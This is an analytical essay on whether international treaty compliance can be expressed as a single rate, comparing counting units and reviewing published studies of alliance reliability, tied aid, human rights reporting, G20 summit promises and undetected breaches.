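Neither Simmons nor Chayes and Chayes set out the case against a general compliance rate step by step, but it has four premises:

1. A rate needs a countable unit, so that breaches and opportunities for breach are things of the same kind.
2. Treaties do not define such a unit.
3. The units that a researcher could choose give different rates for the same conduct.
4. There is no neutral reason to choose one of these units over the others.

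If all four are true, a general rate of first-order compliance reflects the researcher's choice of unit as much as the behaviour of states.

A hypothetical treaty shows how much the rates can differ. It has 50 parties and 10 duties and has been in force for four years. Twelve parties have committed 30 breaches, all of the same duty. No party breached it more than once in a year, so each breach falls in a separate party-year (one party in one year). Only 15 parties, including the 12 violators, ever had a motive to breach this duty, and they had it in all four years.

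| Unit | Number kept | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-duty-years | 1,970 | 2,000 | 98.5% |
| Duties that no party broke | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Party-years, for the one duty with breaches | 170 | 200 | 85% |
| Parties with a clean record | 38 | 50 | 76% |
| Party-years with a motive, for the same duty | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Treaties without a breach | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Henkin could cite the top row, and a realist could cite the 50 percent. Neither would have made an arithmetical mistake.

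### The candidate units

The treaty seems a natural unit to count, since it is what states negotiate and ratify, but nearly every large treaty would fail if one lapse by one party counted as failure. Chayes and Chayes argue that parties should instead ask whether overall compliance is "acceptable", given the interests the treaty protects. That is a sensible way to run a treaty, but counting compliant treaties this way requires someone to decide first what is acceptable.

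An average over treaties also gives each one the same weight, so an air-route agreement would count as much as the UN Charter. In the count that Simmons cites in her 2010 review, nine in ten treaties are bilateral, so the average would mainly describe those. The number of treaties also depends on how "treaty" is defined. Chayes and Chayes cite a study that found 10,189 American treaties and other international agreements made between 1789 and 1979. International law calls all of these treaties, but American law uses the word only for those that the Senate approved.

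Counting parties suits someone who thinks of states as either reliable or unreliable, but it treats a state that lapsed once the same as one that lapsed every year. It also makes old treaties look worse than new ones. If every party has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year, about 81 percent will have no breaches after four years but only 36 percent after twenty, even though the parties' behaviour has not changed.

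A count of duties depends on how the drafters divided the text. If they had split each of the nine duties that no state broke in the invented treaty into two paragraphs, there would be 19 duties and 3,800 party-duty-years, and the rate would rise from 98.5 to 99.2 percent without any state acting differently. The count also gives a duty to file a report the same weight as a duty not to build a weapon.

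Party-years are convenient because governments and international organisations publish much of their data annually. For a single standing duty, the party-year is probably the least arbitrary of these units, because it does not depend on how the drafters numbered their paragraphs and it accounts for how long each state has been bound. But it treats a breach that lasted a day the same as one that lasted all year.

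Some researchers have looked for a unit outside the treaties. Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, object that Henkin's sentence means little without a metric for acts of noncompliance. Their unit is one country's position on one UN General Assembly resolution. They identified 188 resolutions on violations of international law between 1946 and 2023, which gave them 23,405 observations. They count a vote for a resolution as compliance and a vote against it as noncompliance or support for the violator.

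These positions are easy to count, but they record a government's view of another state's conduct. A government can vote to condemn an invasion while breaking its own trade agreements. Dothan and colleagues also compute a continuous score by multiplying each vote by a measure of how far the voting country's institutions differ from the violator's. Two countries that vote identically can therefore get different compliance scores. This approach may be useful for studying how attitudes to violations spread, but it does not measure the rate at which states keep their promises.

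### Prohibitions that states keep by doing nothing

A state that has promised not to attack its neighbours keeps that promise every day it does not attack them, even when nobody in its government is thinking about it.

This can make the denominator enormous. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. If wars broke out between three of those pairs in one year, 99.98 percent of pairs would have kept the peace, but nobody would call it a good year for international law. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, makes the same point about forecasting war, calling the base rate for all pairs of countries "almost useless" because most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have no active dispute and no mobilised forces.

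The size of the time unit also affects the compliance rate, but only for some breaches. Suppose a state secretly keeps a banned stockpile for six months of the year. It has complied about half the time, whether the researcher counts in months or days. But if the breach is a single missile test, the state's compliance rate for the year is 0 percent counted in years, 92 percent in months (11 of 12) and 99.7 percent in days (364 of 365). With still smaller units, such as hours or minutes, the rate approaches 100 percent.

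For momentary breaches, a frequency works better than a percentage. The librarian with the rule against talking can report three conversations per opening hour. Iraq began two invasions in 100 border-years, or 0.02 per border-year. Using border-days gives a smaller number for the same frequency, just as a speed stays the same in miles or kilometres per hour.

A frequency can also give a negotiator the probability she needs, once she says how long the agreement must last. If breaches occur at a constant frequency of *λ* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is

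*p* = *e*^(−*λt*).

With *λ* at 0.02, *p* is 96 percent for two years, 94 percent for three and 82 percent for ten. A negotiator whose possible loss is nineteen times her possible gain needs more than 95 percent, so she could accept this risk in a two-year agreement but not in a three-year one. Real risks are rarely constant. Iraq was more likely to invade Iran in 1980, after a revolution had disrupted the Iranian army, than in 1975, when the two countries had just settled their border dispute.

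Even with time measured this way, the frequency depends on which cases are included. Chayes and Chayes do not mention Iraq's border with Syria. Adding it brings the total to 120 border-years and reduces the frequency to about 0.017. Including every country in the world would reduce it almost to zero.

Political scientists who study wars and revolutions have a similar problem when they choose peaceful cases for comparison. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose including cases without the outcome only if it was possible there. Applied to treaties, this principle would exclude a landlocked country with no ships when measuring compliance with a rule on discharging oil at sea. If ten of the 50 parties to the invented treaty could not break the troublesome duty, excluding them would lower the compliance rate for that duty from 85 to 81 percent.

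The rule works less well when possibility is a matter of degree. *Appendix F*, a methodological note on negative cases, says the rule is most useful for theories that sort cases into types or use yes-or-no logic, and less useful for theories about probabilities. Indonesia could conceivably attack Bolivia, so a strict reading of the rule would keep that pair in the denominator, along with thousands of others like it.

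### Counting only occasions with a motive

Realists would prefer a stricter filter that keeps only cases where a state had a reason to break the rule. Conflict research suggests that such a filter can be informative. Rao describes the International Crisis Behavior project, a dataset of crises since the end of the First World War that includes only cases where leaders saw a serious threat, had little time to react and might have ended up fighting. About a quarter of the crises since 1945 involved no violence, and 17 percent became full-scale wars.

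Within this group, the rate of escalation varied widely with the details of the crisis. Crises that began with a violent act escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war 61 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those that began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation. The rate was 69 percent when leaders saw the threat as existential and 37 percent when the stakes were lower. An analyst watching troops gather on a border can use these rates, but not the rate for all pairs of countries.

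A similar dataset for treaties would list the occasions when keeping a promise had become burdensome. But motives are hard to observe, and researchers may be tempted to infer them from what states did. In the invented treaty, a researcher who assumes that only the 12 violators had a motive to break the duty will count 48 party-years instead of 60, and the compliance rate will fall from 50 to 37.5 percent. If she assumes that they had a motive only in the years when they broke it, she will count 30 party-years, all with breaches, and the rate will be zero. Her definition of a motive would then guarantee the finding that states break their promises whenever they have a reason to.

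A treaty may also change the motive. Suppose a government could earn $10 million by exceeding its fishing quota, but expects to lose $12 million in penalties and goodwill. A researcher who counts only governments that would gain on balance from cheating will leave it out. The better the penalties work, the more such governments drop out of the denominator, until only those the treaty failed to deter remain. The researcher should therefore include every government that could have earned the $10 million. But then she has to estimate what cheating would have been worth without the treaty, which nobody can observe directly.

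It is also unclear whose motive to count. Chayes and Chayes list the bodies that normally take part in American arms control negotiations, including the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency. Each has its own view of the national interest. The air force may want to test a banned missile when the diplomats do not, in which case the government has no single motive.

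Chayes and Chayes have a deeper reason to resist this filter. They argue that governments are short of time and expertise, so officials usually follow an established rule instead of reassessing its advantages and disadvantages. An official who proposed an outright violation would have to make a strong case. If they are right, there are many years in which states comply without deciding whether to. A realist would exclude those years because nothing tested the state's promise. Chayes and Chayes see not reopening the question as part of how treaties work, so for them, excluding those years would discard many of the treaty's successes. Better data on motives would not resolve this disagreement.

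A researcher can at least avoid circularity by choosing signs of temptation before looking at who complied. The sign might be a sharp rise in the price of fish for a fishing quota, or a surge of imports in an industry with many voters for a tariff agreement. In 1998 Simmons recommended studying cases in which a shift in a state's interests had made an earlier commitment inconvenient or burdensome, as happened when the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court to protect Americans from the court. Rao similarly advises analysts to rely on the documented record of what each side did instead of guessing at private beliefs. His own example does not entirely avoid the problem, since the crisis dataset depends on what leaders perceived, which somebody has to judge from the records.

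### Whether a purpose can choose the unit

Chayes and Chayes think that researchers should choose a starting assumption for its usefulness to their inquiry, not for its truth. A game theorist may do well to assume that states constantly calculate their interests. Chayes and Chayes want to find ways to improve compliance, so they assume that states generally tend to comply, which directs their attention to institutions and procedures as well as sanctions.

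This is reasonable advice for planning research, but a negotiator cannot choose a probability just because it is helpful. If she assumes her partner will comply and is wrong, she bears the loss. The idea works better for choosing a unit, because a specific question often leaves few sensible options.

If the negotiator wants to know whether a new partner will get through four years without breaking the troublesome duty, the relevant unit is the party. The rate is 76 percent if she knows nothing else about it. If she can estimate the chance *q* that the partner will have a motive, she can do better. Of the 15 parties with a motive, three kept a clean record, or 20 percent, and all 35 of the others did. Her estimate is therefore

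*p* = 0.2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.8*q*.

Among the 50 parties, *q* is 30 percent, which gives 76 percent again, so these two rates describe the same facts at different levels of detail. If she needs *p* above 80 percent, she should sign only if *q* is below 25 percent, and if she needs 95 percent, only if *q* is below about 6 percent. Her advisers would do better to investigate the partner's motives than to argue over the right general rate.

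Someone assigning blame needs a count of breaches for each party, because the 12 violators had different records. The three parties that had a motive to breach and still complied deserve a good deal of praise, while the 35 without a motive deserve little. A treaty designer would look at the compliance rate for each duty. Nine of the ten duties have no breaches and the tenth has a compliance rate of 85 percent, so extra inspectors should go there. The overall rate of 98.5 percent would be useless to her because it averages the tenth duty with the other nine.

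The purpose of measuring compliance does not settle every choice about how to measure it. Forecasters still have to pick a period, and people who assign blame will disagree about whether to include states that lacked the means to comply. Henkin and the realists were also asking whether international law matters in world politics, a broader question that does not determine which unit to count.

The premise that there is no neutral reason to choose a unit is therefore true of the general debate but too strong for many practical questions. The premise that treaties do not define a unit also has exceptions. A duty to submit a report every year or destroy a stockpile by a fixed date specifies its own unit, and researchers have published rates for several rules of this kind. Where different units are possible, they give different rates, as is common in other fields. Flying looks much safer than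 driving per mile travelled, but the difference is smaller per journey because flights are longer. Air travel still has an accident rate, but the figure needs to be stated with its unit.

The argument supports only the claim that first-order compliance in general has no single rate. The main obstacle is choosing whether to count treaties, parties or temptations. Simmons wrote in 2010 that the data for assessing compliance had become far more extensive in only a few years, but more data cannot settle that choice. The objection does not apply to a rate for a named duty, over a stated period and among stated parties.

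### Choosing past cases for a new treaty

A new treaty has no compliance record, so the negotiator has to use the compliance rate of older ones. Forecasters call this a base rate, and they call the group of past cases it comes from the *reference class*. Every treaty belongs to many reference classes. An agreement between two rivals to limit a weapon is an arms control treaty, a bilateral treaty, a treaty between rivals and perhaps a treaty with inspections, and each of these classes may have a different compliance rate.

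The broadest group of treaties has the most cases but may have little in common with the new treaty. Suppose a researcher pools 90 easy treaties that states keep 99 percent of the time with ten demanding ones that they keep 60 percent of the time. The average, 95.1 percent, is slightly too low for the next easy treaty and far too high for the next demanding one. Adding another thousand treaties in the same proportions would not correct either error.

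Fields of law do seem to differ in this way. *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* describes human rights violations as continuing with "alarming regularity", which is hard to reconcile with Henkin's sentence if that sentence applies to each field separately. A research review from the Lieber Institute at West Point describes compliance with the law of war as varying between conflicts and between the parties fighting them. A single state's record may also differ between fields, and its history of paying debts may be a poor guide to how it treats prisoners. Simmons discusses work suggesting that governments can cultivate several reputations at once, and that a reputation earned in one field may have little force in an unrelated one.

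*International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era*, however, proposes a "broken windows" theory of international law, in which widespread violations of some rules probably make others harder to enforce. If this is right, a negotiator working on a trade agreement should pay some attention to what is happening in human rights. The theory would be a reason to watch for a decline in compliance across fields, but it would not mean that every field has the same compliance rate.

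Statisticians have a compromise between the broad group and the narrow one, called partial pooling. Suppose the negotiator finds *n* earlier treaties much like hers, and states kept a share *s* of them. The rate in the broad group is *r*, and she decides that this rate is worth as much as *k* additional similar cases. Her estimate is

*p* = (*ns* + *kr*)/(*n* + *k*).

If states complied with four of eight similar treaties, and the broad rate is 95 percent, *p* is 59 percent when *k* is 2, 72.5 percent when *k* is 8 and 87.5 percent when *k* is 40. The more the groups within the broad class differ, the smaller *k* should be. With many groups and good records she could estimate *k* from the data, but with a handful of comparable treaties she has to use her judgement. If she needs *p* to be above 80 percent, she should sign when *k* is 40 and refuse when it is 8.

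## Treaty promises for which a rate has been counted

Some treaty promises fall due on occasions that can be counted, so researchers can calculate how often they are kept. If two governments agree to defend each other, the promise falls due when somebody attacks one of them. A historian can list the attacks and check what the other government did. Other promises name a figure to reach or a date to meet, which can also be checked. Researchers have calculated rates for several such promises, and they have worked longest on military alliances. Their estimates of how often allies kept their promises range from 14 to 75 percent, because they have counted different occasions in different periods and disagreed about what an ally had to do.

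### How often allies have kept their promises

In 1980 Alan Sabrosky published one of the first statistical studies of whether allies join each other's wars. For wars between 1816 and 1965 in which a participant had an ally, he checked whether the ally joined on the same side. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that 27 percent did. (A footnote in the review says 20 percent, but the higher figure fits better with how other researchers describe the early findings.) Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23 percent in a similar study.

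Early studies implied that allies desert each other three times out of four, which would make it hard to see why governments form alliances. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that these studies had counted the wrong thing. Many alliance treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require anybody to fight. A study that counts only who joined the war records a failure when an ally keeps a promise to stay neutral.

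Their method had four steps:

1. Take a list of wars and find every participant that belonged to an alliance at the time.
2. Read the treaty to see whether the war met its conditions. Lawyers call the event that activates an alliance the *casus foederis*.
3. Drop the alliances whose conditions the war did not meet.
4. Compare what the ally did with what it had promised.

An ally that had promised to fight kept its promise only if it fought on its partner's side. An ally that had promised neutrality could keep its promise by staying out or by joining its partner, which was more than it had promised. Fighting against a partner always counted as a violation. Each alliance counted as a separate case, so one war could produce several. By these rules, states honoured their alliances in 74.5 percent of cases between 1816 and 1945.

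The counting rules can greatly change the rate. Suppose, using numbers invented to match the published rates, that a state at war had an ally on 100 occasions and the ally joined in on 25 of them, a rate of 25 percent. In 45 of the other cases, the treaty covered a different enemy or a different part of the world. Dropping those cases leaves 25 out of 55, or 45 percent. Of the 30 remaining allies that stayed out, 16 had promised only to be neutral. Counting them as successes gives 41 out of 55, or 74.5 percent. The rate nearly triples, although every state did the same thing in all three calculations. In the real studies, the coding rules cannot explain the whole difference, because Sabrosky's period was twenty years longer.

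Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, updated the data and extended them to 2003. They found that states had honoured their commitments only 50 percent of the time, and that the rate differed sharply before and after the Second World War. An unpublished paper by Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay had already found a rate of 52 percent for 1816 to 1991.

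The change is clearest for defence pacts, in which allies promise to help each other if attacked. Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found allies kept these promises 41.18 percent of the time over the whole period and 13.95 percent from 1945 onwards. She also counts 59 occasions before 1945 and 43 afterwards. These figures imply that allies kept 36 of 59 promises in the earlier period (61 percent) and six of 43 in the later one.

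### The cases behind the low figure

The later rate is based on only six successes, so a few disputed cases can change it noticeably. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded the alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their source on who fought in each war did not list New Zealand, though a later edition does. Correcting this entry raises the rate from 14 to 16 percent.

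In 1969 El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war, the Football War. The United States had promised to defend both countries through two regional treaties. Defending one would have meant fighting the other, so the United States could not comply under the coding rule. Both treaties appear in the data as violated.

Storm examines the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. In late August, Chinese forces began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, and fired nearly 475,000 rounds at Kinmen in six weeks. The United States, which had a defence treaty with Taiwan, sent howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted supply boats and drew up plans that included nuclear strikes. The missiles helped Taiwan win the air battles that followed, and China declared a ceasefire in October. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann still recorded the American promise as violated, because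 they counted a state as taking part in a war only if it lost at least 100 people in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops.

The treaty required each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". On a literal reading, the United States complied, because it sent missiles and escorted boats. But American officials' statements before and during the crisis went further than the treaty. Storm concludes that the text and the statements together may have created a duty to use force, though possibly a moral rather than a legal one. She recommends counting support short of war and measuring reliability by degrees.

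A broader definition would fit cases like Taiwan better, but it would also make the rate easier to inflate, because nearly every government sends its ally something, if only a message of support. A researcher who counts arms and training as fulfilment needs to decide how much is enough before she looks at what each ally sent. The best guide is what the treaty required. Where its wording is as loose as this, she could report the rate under both the broader and the narrower definition.

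The later cases are also not independent of each other. They come from only 20 wars, and the Six-Day War of 1967 alone supplies six. The Arab League appears seven times and is recorded as violated each time. One of those entries is for the Gulf War of 1991, in which Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia fought to free Kuwait from Iraq. All five countries were members of the League. Counting by alliance records this as one failure, although counting by individual ally would credit the states that helped.

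The most recent revision is *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), which uses new data and several alternative sources to estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years. It still finds lower reliability after the Second World War, especially for alliances with many members, but attributes the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

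| Study | Period | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Ally joined the war on the same side | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Ally did what the treaty required in that war | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all promises | 1816–2003 | The same, with updated data | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1945–2003 | Ally fought for its partner | 13.95% |
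| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | The alliance's promise was fulfilled, under revised coding | About 67% |

For the whole period, two-thirds is probably the best single estimate, since it comes from the newest data and was tested under several coding rules. The evidence for a decline after 1945 is good because studies using different data agree on it. The figure of 14 percent is much less certain, and it is not a sound estimate of the chance that a present-day ally will help.

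### Tied aid, overdue reports and summit promises

In 2001, donor governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed to reduce the share of their foreign aid that is "tied", meaning that the recipient has to spend it on goods and services from the donor country. Tying aid pleases the donor's exporters but makes the aid less effective. The agreement was a recommendation, so it did not bind the donors legally, but anyone with a breakdown of a donor's aid can calculate how much of it is tied.

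Carcelli, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements*, collected data on this agreement for individual agencies within each government. She theorized that when many ministries give aid, some are shielded from pressure to comply. She found that ministries with other main purposes, such as labour, energy and the interior, were significantly less likely to comply than traditional development agencies. States with many aid agencies also complied less than states with a simpler structure.

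Her results compare agencies with each other and states with each other, and do not yield one general rate. A rate would also depend on whether it counted agencies or money. If a donor's development agency gives $900 million, all untied, and five other ministries give $20 million each, all tied, then 90 percent of the aid is untied but only one of the six agencies has complied. The first figure would matter more to a recipient government, and the second to an official trying to find the source of the problem.

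The main UN human rights treaties require states to submit reports by set deadlines. A 2012 review published by Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, found that states had submitted on time only 16 percent of the reports due in 2010 and 2011. Including reports up to a year late raised the figure to only about a third.

These figures are low for a duty that demands little compared with going to war for an ally. They suggest that a promise can be easy to count and fairly easy to keep, yet often be broken. Reporting late also has few consequences for a government, and the ministry that has to write the report may be short of staff. The count measures only punctuality, so it can include false reports that arrived on time.

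Researchers measuring compliance with reporting requirements must choose whether to count missed deadlines or states with overdue reports. The Convention against Torture requires a first report within a year of joining and another every four years. A state that joined twenty years ago and has never reported has missed five deadlines but would count as only one state with an overdue report.

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto measures compliance with less exact promises. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, issue a long declaration after each summit, and the promises in it are political, not legally binding. The researchers identify the specific promises of future action, which may number more than 200, and select a much smaller set, often around twenty, to reflect the summit's priorities and range of subjects. For each one, they write guidelines on what would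 count as compliance, then check what every member did before the next summit.

A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. If the average score is *s*, the group converts it to a percentage with

*C* = 100 × (*s* + 1)/2.

The long-run average is about 70 percent, which corresponds to a score of +0.4. This average is easy to misread because different records can produce it. Members would score +0.4 if they fully complied 70 percent of the time and failed the other 30 percent, or if they fully complied 40 percent of the time and partly complied the other 60 percent. If every member partly kept every promise, the average would be 50 percent, even though no member had fully kept any of them.

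The average score also depends on which promises are selected, and 20 priority commitments are not a random sample of 200. Leaders may try harder to keep their priority commitments, or those commitments may be harder to carry out, and the average alone is not enough to tell which. The scores are most useful for comparing members on the same promises, since the selection and guidelines are then the same for everyone.

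### What makes a promise countable

An alliance has a trigger, the tied-aid agreement has a number, and a reporting duty has a date. Researchers can use these to decide which occasions to include. Each promise also leaves a public record, so somebody other than the state can check what happened on each occasion. The G20's promises are often less specific, so analysts have to supply some of the detail themselves by choosing an end date and writing guidelines.

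These features also make a breach harder to hide or explain away. Simmons notes that precise wording narrows the range of reasonable interpretations, leaving a state less room to deny a violation. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, adds that violations are easier to detect when standards are clear. He also points out that trade agreements can rely on companies to complain when a foreign government breaks the rules, because the companies lose money. A breach of a security agreement may have no such victim to report it.

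Drafters can therefore make compliance with a treaty easier to measure by writing specific promises. "Reduce stocks to 100 tonnes by 1 January 2030, and publish the amount every year" gives a researcher a target, a deadline and a series of reports to check. With "reduce stocks substantially", she has almost nothing to count. Specific promises also create more ways to be in breach. A government that reaches 100 tonnes two days late has broken the specific promise but might have kept the vague one, so a lower compliance rate does not necessarily mean worse behaviour.

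### Using a narrow rate

A negotiator deciding whether to rely on an ally's promise to fight can start from these rates. As with signing a treaty, relying on an ally that keeps its promise with probability *p* is worthwhile when the possible loss is less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the possible gain. That limit is about 2.9 times the gain at the 74.5 percent rate from Leeds and colleagues, twice the gain at the newer estimate of two-thirds, equal to the gain at 50 percent, and about a sixth of the gain at 13.95 percent. Because the choice of study could easily change her decision, she would do better to find past cases like hers than to use the best-known figure.

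She should next adjust for the ally's situation. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, is the researchers' own account of their work in *The Journal of Politics* on whether democracies make better allies. It concludes that reliability depends more on the strategic setting and on opportunities to back out than on domestic institutions. If so, she should ask what her ally would gain by staying out of a war before she asks how it elects its leaders.

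Kaplow argues that in agreements where each state complies only if enough others do, governments look at the agreement's record when deciding whether to keep complying, so compliance encourages more compliance and a run of violations leads to more violations. He found strong support for this in data on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. In such an agreement, the long-run average compliance rate may be a poor guide to next year, particularly just after several members have cheated.

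A general figure combining all these rates, which Henkin's sentence seems to imply, would mean very little. Suppose a researcher pools the 102 occasions for defence pacts, on 42 of which allies kept their promises, with 1,000 human rights reports, of which 160 arrived on time. The pooled rate is 18 percent, which mostly measures whether reports arrived on time. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 29 percent, but treats the two duties as equally important for no particular reason. Adding the G20 scores would mix in partial credit and promises that no state was legally bound to keep.

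The promises that researchers can count are unlikely to be typical of the rest, so more studies would not solve this. Governments may agree to a firm number when they are confident of meeting it and insist on vague language otherwise, which would make countable promises easier to keep than average. They may also ask for firm numbers from partners they distrust, which would make countable promises harder to keep than average, and both probably happen.

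### Occasions that states avoid

Even for a single kind of promise, governments' expectations partly determine which occasions appear in the data. Attackers prefer victims whose allies will stay out of the war. Suppose that half of 100 alliances would hold 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent, for an average of 60 percent. If attackers test ten of the strong alliances and 30 of the weak ones, allies will keep their promises in 18 of 40 cases, or 45 percent. Even if every case is coded correctly, that rate understates how reliable alliances are in general.

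The effect may have grown since 1945. According to Storm, 53 percent of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 faced at least one test, compared with 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. The United States had 19 defence alliances in the later period, but Storm counts only five wartime tests of its promises, excluding cases where it had no duty to help or was itself the ally under attack. None of the five involves NATO. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data include only wars between states. If states refrained from attacking NATO's members because they believed the alliance would hold, that success would not appear in a count of wartime tests.

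Governments that expect to default can distort the rate in the other direction. *Previous commitments & future promises* points out that most research examines whether states keep their commitments when called upon, but a state can often avoid being called upon. It can limit the treaty to narrow circumstances, press its partner to settle a dispute before it becomes a war, or leave the treaty. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after giving the required year's notice. The withdrawal was lawful and no war was under way, so it does not count as a broken promise, although Taiwan lost the protection.

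Similar choices affect the other rates. A government that does not want to report on torture can stay out of the convention, and one that expects to miss an aid target can argue for a lower target. These decisions tend to raise measured compliance, while attackers' choices tend to lower the rate for alliances. Nobody knows whether the two effects are similar in size, so a researcher cannot assume they cancel out.

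## Deciding what counts as a breach, and breaches nobody finds

Once researchers have chosen which occasions to count, they must decide how often a state broke its promise. A government may deny that its conduct was a breach or hide the breach so well that nobody counts it.

### Why breaches are disputed

Chayes and Chayes describe three circumstances that often lie behind an apparent violation: the treaty's wording is unclear, the state lacks the means to comply, or the required change takes time. They treat these as legal defences that a state can offer when another state accuses it of a breach. If the defence succeeds, they write, the conduct is not strictly a violation.

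The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, shows how imprecise wording can make it unclear what counts as a breach. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the country and face outward, but it did not specify a distance from the border. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border and pointing across Siberia. Soviet officials claimed that this radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but they eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. A researcher who sets the limit of the periphery at 300 kilometres from the border will count the earlier radars as breaches too, while one who sets it at 500 kilometres will count only Krasnoyarsk.

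More precise wording leaves less room for this kind of dispute, but it also creates loopholes. The GATT prohibited import quotas. When American steel producers demanded protection during the Nixon administration, government lawyers arranged for Japanese companies to limit their own sales "voluntarily". This had much the same effect on steel imports as a quota, but it kept to the letter of the rule because the United States had not imposed one.

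The compliance rate also depends on how the researcher treats partial performance. Suppose five countries promise to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent and achieve cuts of 42, 31, 29, 27 and 8 percent. Under a strict test, two complied, a rate of 40 percent. If the researcher forgives shortfalls of up to three percentage points, the rate is 80 percent. Putnam (2019) points out that compliance can be a yes-or-no question or a matter of degree. If it is a matter of degree, the size of each shortfall matters too. When each country gets credit for the share of its promise that it kept, and no extra credit for doing more, the average is about 83 percent.

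The result also depends on when the researcher checks. If the country at 27 percent reaches 30 percent a year late, a researcher who checks only at the deadline will record a failure, while one who checks two years after it may record a success.

Some governments try to comply but cannot. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their yearly consumption of ozone-damaging CFCs. According to Chayes and Chayes, an expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the data.

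These defences affect a compliance rate differently. If a government's reading of an ambiguous text is right, it did what the rule required and there is no breach to count. A government that failed to do what the rule required because it lacked trained staff is less to blame, but it still breached the rule. Whether lateness is a breach depends on the text, because many treaties include a transitional period, and a state that uses one is still complying. A researcher who removes every excused failure from the count of breaches is measuring how often states were to blame for failing to comply, which is narrower than how often they failed.

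### An acceptable level of compliance

Chayes and Chayes explain their standard of "acceptable" overall compliance by comparing a treaty to a speed limit. Traffic on American interstate highways moves at perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police rarely stop anyone for that. The authorities only want to keep speeding within tolerable bounds.

The acceptable level of compliance varies between treaties and over time. Governments have been strict about nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s American pressure ended projects in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Parties to the convention on trade in endangered species usually tolerated more lapses. But after elephant numbers fell sharply in the 1980s, the United States and several European governments pressed Japan to accept a ban on trading ivory. The convention allowed Japan to opt out of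 the ban, so these governments were refusing to tolerate something that would have been legal.

An economist might set the acceptable level of compliance at the point where enforcing one more unit would cost as much as that unit is worth. Chayes and Chayes reply that nobody can put numbers on these costs and benefits, so the parties settle the level through politics.

One objection is that if compliance is acceptable whenever the parties accept it, a treaty that they all quietly ignore has no compliance problem. Powerful states may also get their excuses accepted more easily. The danger seems greatest for human rights treaties, since a government loses little when another government tortures its own citizens, and may prefer not to complain. Chayes and Chayes themselves observe that officials carrying out a rule often take away what lawmakers granted in it.

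Suppose two treaties each create 100 occasions for compliance. States depart from the first 20 times, and the other parties accept 18 of those departures. States depart from the second five times, and the other parties accept none. If only unaccepted departures count as breaches, the compliance rate is 98 percent for the first treaty and 95 percent for the second, even though states departed from the first four times as often.

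A researcher can record departures from the rule separately from how the other parties reacted to them. In the speed-limit comparison, a driver who is five miles an hour over the limit is still speeding even if no officer cares. Similarly, the Krasnoyarsk radar was a breach of the ABM Treaty, even though the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over it and the treaty stayed in force.

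Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice can establish their agreement about what a treaty means, so conduct they all accept may in time become lawful. Silence from a few governments is much weaker evidence of agreement. Simmons describes constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, as holding that compliance standards are social creations that the analyst must not impose. That approach can explain how the parties judge each other, but it makes compliance rates very hard to compare across treaties.

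### Breaches found and breaches committed

Nobody can argue about a breach that nobody knows about. If *B* is the number of breaches that states commit and *d* is the detection probability, the chance that any one of them is found, then the expected number of findings is

*F* = *dB*, which gives the estimate *B* = *F*/*d*.

Six detected breaches suggest a total of about 10 if monitors find 60 percent of breaches, and about 60 if they find 10 percent. If there were 100 occasions for compliance, counting only the detected breaches gives a compliance rate of 94 percent, but the real rate is about 90 percent with the better monitoring and about 40 percent with the worse.

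The number of breaches found can also rise while compliance improves. Suppose states commit 20 breaches in one year and inspectors find four of them. The parties then hire more inspectors. The next year states commit only 10 breaches, perhaps because they fear getting caught, but the inspectors find six.

A clean record may be weak evidence of compliance. If each breach has an independent chance *d* of discovery, the chance that monitors miss all *B* breaches is (1 − *d*)^*B*. With five breaches and a 10 percent chance of discovering each, monitors would miss all five 59 percent of the time.

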